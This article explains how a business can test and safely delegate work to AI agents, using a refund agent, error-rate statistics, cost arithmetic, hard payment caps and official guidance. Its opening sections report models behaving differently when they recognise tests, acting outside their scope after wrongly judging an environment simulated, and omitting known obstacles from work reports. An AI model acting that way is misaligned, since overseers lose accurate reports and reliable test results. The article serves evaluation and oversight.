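In the Codex simulation, written signs of recognition appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded those runs, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes recognition less likely to explain the whole improvement, but the check is partial because unwritten recognition could still explain some of it.

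A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse in it than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes correctly identified mistakes in AISI's simulated world. If the model attacked only when it rightly concluded that the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger in real use. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its results.

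However, a model can be wrong about what is simulated. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope. An agent that behaves badly only when it thinks its environment is simulated can therefore still do real harm.

More realistic tests reduce the problem in both directions. OpenAI checked its Codex simulation by showing a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. With GPT-6 Astra, the model chose the simulated record as the real one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing, at least to that model.

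### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had only recently resumed training its most capable models after a pause and had cut off their internet access.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report for the new model. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI is investigating the cause of the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

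OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, yet the next release had a weakness in the same area. The omissions may well have been rarer than in GPT-6.1 Astra, but without comparable figures for that model, an outsider can't tell whether the newer one improved enough or OpenAI accepted a lower standard. These omissions are a practical problem for a company that delegates work, because a clerk who reads only the agent's summary won't learn that something went wrong.

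thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time. The formula above shows when this would be true. Suppose the measured violation rate stays at 3% while the share of recognised tests rises from 50% to 75%. If the agent never breaks a rule in a test it recognises, its violation rate in the other runs has doubled from 6% to 12%. But if recognition doesn't affect its behaviour, the rate is still 3%. The published scores can't settle which is closer to the truth for GPT-6.2 Astra.

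## From scores to a decision to delegate

To decide whether a refund agent should pay customers without a clerk, a shop needs more than the agent's scores for success, consistency, confidence and violations. It also needs to know how much a mistake costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how much it costs to have people do the same work. Depending on these factors, an agent that gets 92% of refunds right could save a shop money or cause large losses.

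### Reviewed work and final actions

In March 2026 the Princeton researchers responded to a request from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for advice on the security of agents. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person approves the agent's work before it takes effect, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

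If a clerk reviews every proposal, the shop should test the agent and the clerk together. If the agent gets 8% of refunds wrong and the clerk catches three quarters of those mistakes, 2% of refunds still go wrong. The clerk may also catch fewer mistakes over time because of automation bias, people's tendency to over-trust a system that has usually been right.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital technology and media authority, recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate can mean the clerks are approving proposals without checking them, or that the agent is good. The shop can tell the difference by comparing the rate with its test results. If the agent was wrong in 8% of test cases and the clerks reject only 1% of its proposals, they are probably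 missing most of its mistakes. The shop can also include a few proposals it knows are wrong and see whether the clerks catch them.

The harness should release a payment only after a clerk has recorded an approval. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission. A check in code prevents such a misreading from releasing a payment. IMDA also recommends blocking the action by default when no reviewer can be reached.

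Checking a sample of refunds a week later is useful, but it doesn't count as review in this sense because the agent has already paid out the money. An agent checked only this way has to meet the standard for final actions.

### Defining the decision

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how far established engineering methods carry over to AI, says that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. "The refund agent is reliable" has none of these. The shop could test a more specific claim, that the agent correctly decides requests for refunds of up to $100 on damaged goods when customers submit the requests in English through the shop's website.

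The shop then has to write down which tools the agent can call, which records it can open, how much it can pay, and who can withdraw these permissions. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that an agent's authority should come from an explicit and revocable choice, not from default settings or broad consent to a product's terms. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and never more authority than the person it acts for. If a clerk can't refund more than $100, an agent working for that clerk shouldn't be able to either.

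Next comes a list of unacceptable actions. For the refund agent, it might include:

- paying anyone other than the buyer
- paying more than $100 on one order without a manager's approval, whether in one payment or several
- opening the records of a customer who isn't part of the conversation
- accepting a customer's claim that a manager has already approved the refund

Each item needs its own test. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel Engineering checked whether an agent at City Developments, a property company, revealed business data to employees not authorised to see it. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden areas. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. The shop could do the same with a customer who keeps asking about a neighbour's order.

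No such list is complete, so someone should also read a sample of trajectories and look for harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid.

### Running the test

The main set of test cases should be a random sample of last year's requests. The shop also needs a set of deliberately hard cases, such as forged receipts and messages with hidden instructions. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend concentrating some tests on conditions where failures are more likely, as engineers do when they run a machine hot to make it break sooner. The shop should score the two sets separately, since the failure rate on forged receipts is a poor guide to the failure rate on ordinary requests.

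The agent should handle the same requests several times, on copies of the database that the tester restores after each run. The tester then rewords the requests, changes the data formats and makes some of the tools fail. Before any of this starts, the shop should write down the result it requires on each score. Its plan might look like this:

| Score | Test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 500 random requests, four runs each | 92% of runs right, and 85% of requests right in all four |
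| Robustness | The same requests with new wording and faulty tools | At most three points lower |
| Trajectory | All runs | Agent reads the policy before every payment |
| Confidence | Cases above the cut-off for delegation | At least 98% right |
| Minor violations | All runs | At most 2% |
| Severe violations | 2,600 delegated cases | None |
| Handing over | All runs | Every case that needs a manager, and at most 40% of cases in total |

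These figures are invented, but the one for severe violations follows from the cost calculation below. Pan, Hong and Xie sensibly count a justified handover as reliable behaviour, so the figures include a limit on handovers to stop an agent from passing by handing over everything.

A shop that sets its requirements after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the agent has already met. Similarly, if the shop tries twenty confidence cut-offs and keeps the cheapest, part of the saving will be due to luck, so it should choose the cut-off on one set of cases and test it on another.

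### The rule of three

A test without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. Suppose the agent violates a rule with probability $q$ in each run. The chance of $n$ independent runs without a violation is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

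For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, and below 0.01% takes 30,000. One violation raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the checker catches every violation. If the 300 runs consist of 30 requests repeated ten times each, and the agent either always or never breaks a rule on a given request, the shop has tested only 30 cases and the bound is 10%. If the checker catches only half of the violations, the bound from 300 clean independent runs is 2% instead of 1%.

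Repeated attempts also weaken the result. An agent with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. If the developers adjust its instructions after every failure without lowering that rate, and test it up to ten times, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Requiring about 530 clean runs in each attempt would reduce that chance to 5%.

A good agent can also fail the test. If its true violation rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 300 runs. An agent is likely to pass only if its true rate is far below the limit the shop wants to prove.

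### What 1,000 refunds would cost

Suppose the shop has 1,000 refund cases, and a clerk costs $6 per case and never makes a mistake. If the agent decides every case, it makes 78 minor errors that cost $15 each and two severe ones that cost $5,000 each. A minor error might be a refund that is a few dollars too low, and a severe one a large payment to a fraudster.

The agent can also state its confidence before anything is paid. If the harness lets it decide only the 600 cases where it is most confident and sends the other 400 to clerks, the agent makes nine minor errors and an expected 0.3 severe ones. The table adds two more arrangements.

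| Arrangement | Clerks | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide everything | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Agent decides everything | $0 | $1,170 | $10,000 | $11,170 |
| Agent decides the 600 most confident cases | $2,400 | $135 | $1,500 | $4,035 |
| Agent decides 600 cases chosen at random | $2,400 | $702 | $6,000 | $9,102 |
| Clerk reviews every proposal for $3 and misses a quarter of the errors | $3,000 | $293 | $2,500 | $5,793 |

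The agent is right 92% of the time, but letting it decide every case costs nearly twice as much as paying clerks. Severe errors in two cases out of 1,000 account for about 90% of that cost. A new version that halved only the minor errors would therefore still cost more than the clerks.

Selective delegation, where the agent decides some cases and people decide the rest, is the cheapest arrangement in the table. Its entire advantage over the $6,000 for clerks comes from the confidence scores. Without useful scores, the 600 cases are in effect selected at random, and the cost rises to $9,102. This is a realistic risk, because most models' confidence scores did not help select cases in the Princeton study's airline tests. Agreement between repeated runs could also be used to select cases, but it needs the same testing.

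Having a clerk review the agent's proposals saves little, and it costs more than having clerks do the work themselves if the reviewer misses more than about 27% of the errors.

The agent's running cost would not change the ranking. The loop in the Carnegie Mellon comparison cost about seven cents per retail case, or $70 for 1,000. It would matter more if clerks sometimes made expensive mistakes, so a real shop should measure their error rate on the same cases.

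#### How low the severe rate must be

Delegating a group of cases pays if the expected cost of the agent's errors is below the $6 for a clerk. With $m$ for the rate of minor errors and $s$ for the rate of severe ones, the condition is

$$15m + 5{,}000s < 6$$

For the 600 confident cases, the minor error rate $m$ is 1.5% and the severe error rate $s$ is 0.05%, so errors cost about $2.73 per case. Errors in the other 400 cost about $23.84 per case. If $m$ stays at 1.5%, delegating the 600 confident cases stops being cheaper than using clerks once $s$ reaches about 0.12%.

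By the rule of three, the shop needs about 2,600 runs without a severe error to prove that. Only cases the agent would decide itself count, and these make up 60% of the total, so the shop has to run about 4,300 requests. At seven cents each, that costs around $300. Finding thousands of different past requests, and a reliable way to recognise a severe error in each, is harder than paying for the runs.

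Even then, the agent in this example would probably fail the test. Its true rate of severe errors is 0.05%, less than half the limit, but it has only a 27% chance of completing 2,600 runs without one.

Results after deployment can mislead in the other direction. With 0.3 severe errors expected per 1,000 cases, the shop has a 74% chance of seeing none in a batch of 1,000. It would then spend $2,535 and might think the agent is cheaper than it is, because a batch with one severe error costs $7,535.

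### Selecting by kind of case

A company can also decide which kinds of cases to delegate, an approach that works even if the agent can't flag its own likely errors. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business-software company, did this for its internal IT requests. Before putting the agent into service, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

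- About 60% of requests, such as password resets and questions about status, go to the agent alone. It proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it. A reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
- In another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent investigates in a ReAct loop and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to approve it.
- The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases.

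This is a good way to start, because the company can explain and check the rule for every case. But Dayos reports no error rates, so the account doesn't show whether the boundaries are in the right place. The boundary for system access requests looks doubtful. Dayos lets the agent handle these without an engineer because it considers them fully reversible. The company can revoke access, but it can't undo what someone has read in the meantime. And an employee who asks for access he shouldn't have will readily confirm the agent's proposal.

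The shop could combine both methods by sending all cases of suspected fraud to a clerk and using the agent's confidence scores only for the rest.

### Limits and rollback

One objection is that testing can't establish the very low failure rates that autonomous work requires. By the rule of three, demonstrating the success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% that the Princeton researchers ask for would take between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure. Few companies have that many different cases, and the model would be out of date by the time they finished. No number of runs would cover a situation that the test left out.

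The objection is right, and it is a reason not to rely on testing alone. But the shop doesn't need a failure rate for its own sake. It needs to keep the expected loss down, and it can do that by limiting how much one failure costs. If the largest possible loss from a severe error is $L$ and the shop can accept an expected loss of $b$ per case, the number of clean runs it needs is

$$n \approx \frac{3L}{b}$$

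In the example, $L$ is $5,000 and $b$ is about $5.78 (the clerk's $6 minus the cost of minor errors), which gives the 2,600 runs. Now suppose the payment system, not the agent, limits refunds to $100 per order and sends them only to the card the customer used. If that reduces the cost of a severe error to $200, the shop needs only about 104 clean runs. Letting the agent decide all 1,000 cases would then cost $1,570, less than any arrangement in the table, provided no case needs a refund above $100.

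A limit like this has to be in code, because an agent can ignore a written instruction but can't call a tool that the harness doesn't offer. IMDA recommends access controls over written instructions for the same reason. Pan, Hong and Xie add that the check should be a separate program that the agent can't change or switch off.

IMDA's guidance describes a strict version of this at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources signs an authorisation listing the records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms, and the agent never sees names, salaries or bank details. The cap limits the total loss, but by itself it wouldn't stop the agent from swapping two employees' salaries.

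Besides a limit on each payment, the shop needs a daily ceiling on total refunds and an automatic stop when refunds rise far above their usual level. In the cost example, errors are independent, but an agent can make the same mistake every time. If it misreads a policy and pays $100 to each of 1,000 customers who aren't entitled to it, the shop loses $100,000 even though no payment exceeds the limit.

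#### Undoing what went wrong

Reversibility, like a limit, reduces the loss from an error. The shop could hold every payment for a day while another program checks it against the order and the policy. If that catches 90% of severe errors in time, the average loss per severe error falls from $5,000 to $500, and 260 clean runs are enough.

The shop has to test the 90% figure too. It can plant severe errors among the held payments and count how many the check stops. If the check stops 29 out of 29, the shop can be 95% confident that the check catches at least 90% of errors of that kind. Pan, Hong and Xie treat recoverability as a separate dimension of reliability, alongside the four in the Princeton study. They suggest measuring the time to detect a failure, the time to repair it, and how often a rollback succeeds.

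Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. But if the shop restores yesterday's database to remove one wrong refund, it also deletes today's orders. The shop needs a way to reverse a single action, and backups that the agent has no permission to delete. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending an email that reveals a customer's address. For those, the shop can withhold the tool, restrict it to fixed templates, or keep requiring a clerk's approval.

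These controls have drawbacks. A $100 cap sends the woman with the broken $150 coffee machine to a manager every time, and a one-day hold makes every honest customer wait. The evidence for the controls is also more limited than their popularity suggests. Pan, Hong and Xie consider restricting an agent's actions sound engineering practice, but concede that nobody has yet quantified its effect on reliability in service. The arithmetic for a hard cap is still convincing, because the payment system enforces the cap however the agent behaves.

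### Widening permissions and testing again

An agent that passes the test should get its permissions in stages. The refund agent might first answer the same cases as the clerks, who decide each one without seeing its answer. It could then propose decisions for a clerk to approve, later issue store credit of up to $20 by itself, and finally pay refunds of up to $100 in the cases where it is confident. The required result and minimum number of cases for each stage should be set in advance. Pan, Hong and Xie would require human approval for irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in service.

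Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in stages, according to IMDA. From October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and a way to approve outside connections. By May 2026, it was starting to extend access to other agencies, with contractors to follow.

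Once the agent is in service, the shop has to record how many cases it handles as well as how many go wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie illustrate this with self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's drove so much further that their rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's. The review also shows that failures can come in clusters. After a correction for clustering, a slight apparent fall in Waymo's rate was indistinguishable from no change.

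The shop should also keep sending a small random share of the confident cases to clerks, who decide them without seeing the agent's answer. This lets the shop estimate how often common errors occur, though it would take far too long to detect rare severe ones. It also keeps the clerks in practice. Mateescu and IMDA both warn that people who stop doing a job lose the skill to supervise it, and the shop will need that skill if it has to switch the agent off.

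After any change to the system, the old results may no longer hold. IMDA suggests a full review for a new model or more autonomy, but a lighter one for small changes to the instructions. Pan, Hong and Xie want the affected parts retested after any change to the model, tools, instructions or workflow. This stricter rule seems right, because in OpenAI's office tests, written approval rules reduced unauthorised transactions almost as much as switching to a newer model did. To limit the amount of testing, the shop can rerun the tests for severe violations after every change and the whole set after a change of model, harness or tools.

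### What official texts ask for

None of the main official texts sets an error rate below which a company may delegate. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of consistency, in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once those rules apply, *Article 15* (published on the European Commission's website) will require such systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers will have to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems will also have to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this.

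The duty concerns consistent performance, so an agent could probably take a different path each time and still comply. A consistently wrong agent would not comply, because the article also requires accuracy. The appropriate level of performance depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the provision. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

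Singapore's framework is more practical and is written for agents. Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026, recommends that companies test whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, calls the right tools in the right order and copes with errors. It also recommends repeating tests with small variations and trying the agent on whole workflows in realistic conditions. Much of the procedure above follows it, but the framework doesn't set the number of runs or the required results, so each company has to choose them.

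In the United States, NIST is still developing its guidance. In February 2026, it launched an initiative on agent standards that covers industry standards, open protocols and research on security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Under a separate NIST draft on evaluating AI systems, which Pan, Hong and Xie summarise, evaluators state their objectives, build tests for the specific context, take the measurements and then question the evidence.

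On 27 October NIST added ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes voluntary practices that NIST issued with two US security agencies for developers whose agents escape their limits during training or evaluation. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

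A company that follows all this advice can still be liable for its agent's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information its chatbot gave about bereavement fares. One small-claims ruling doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but a company would be unwise to budget on the assumption that it won't be held liable.
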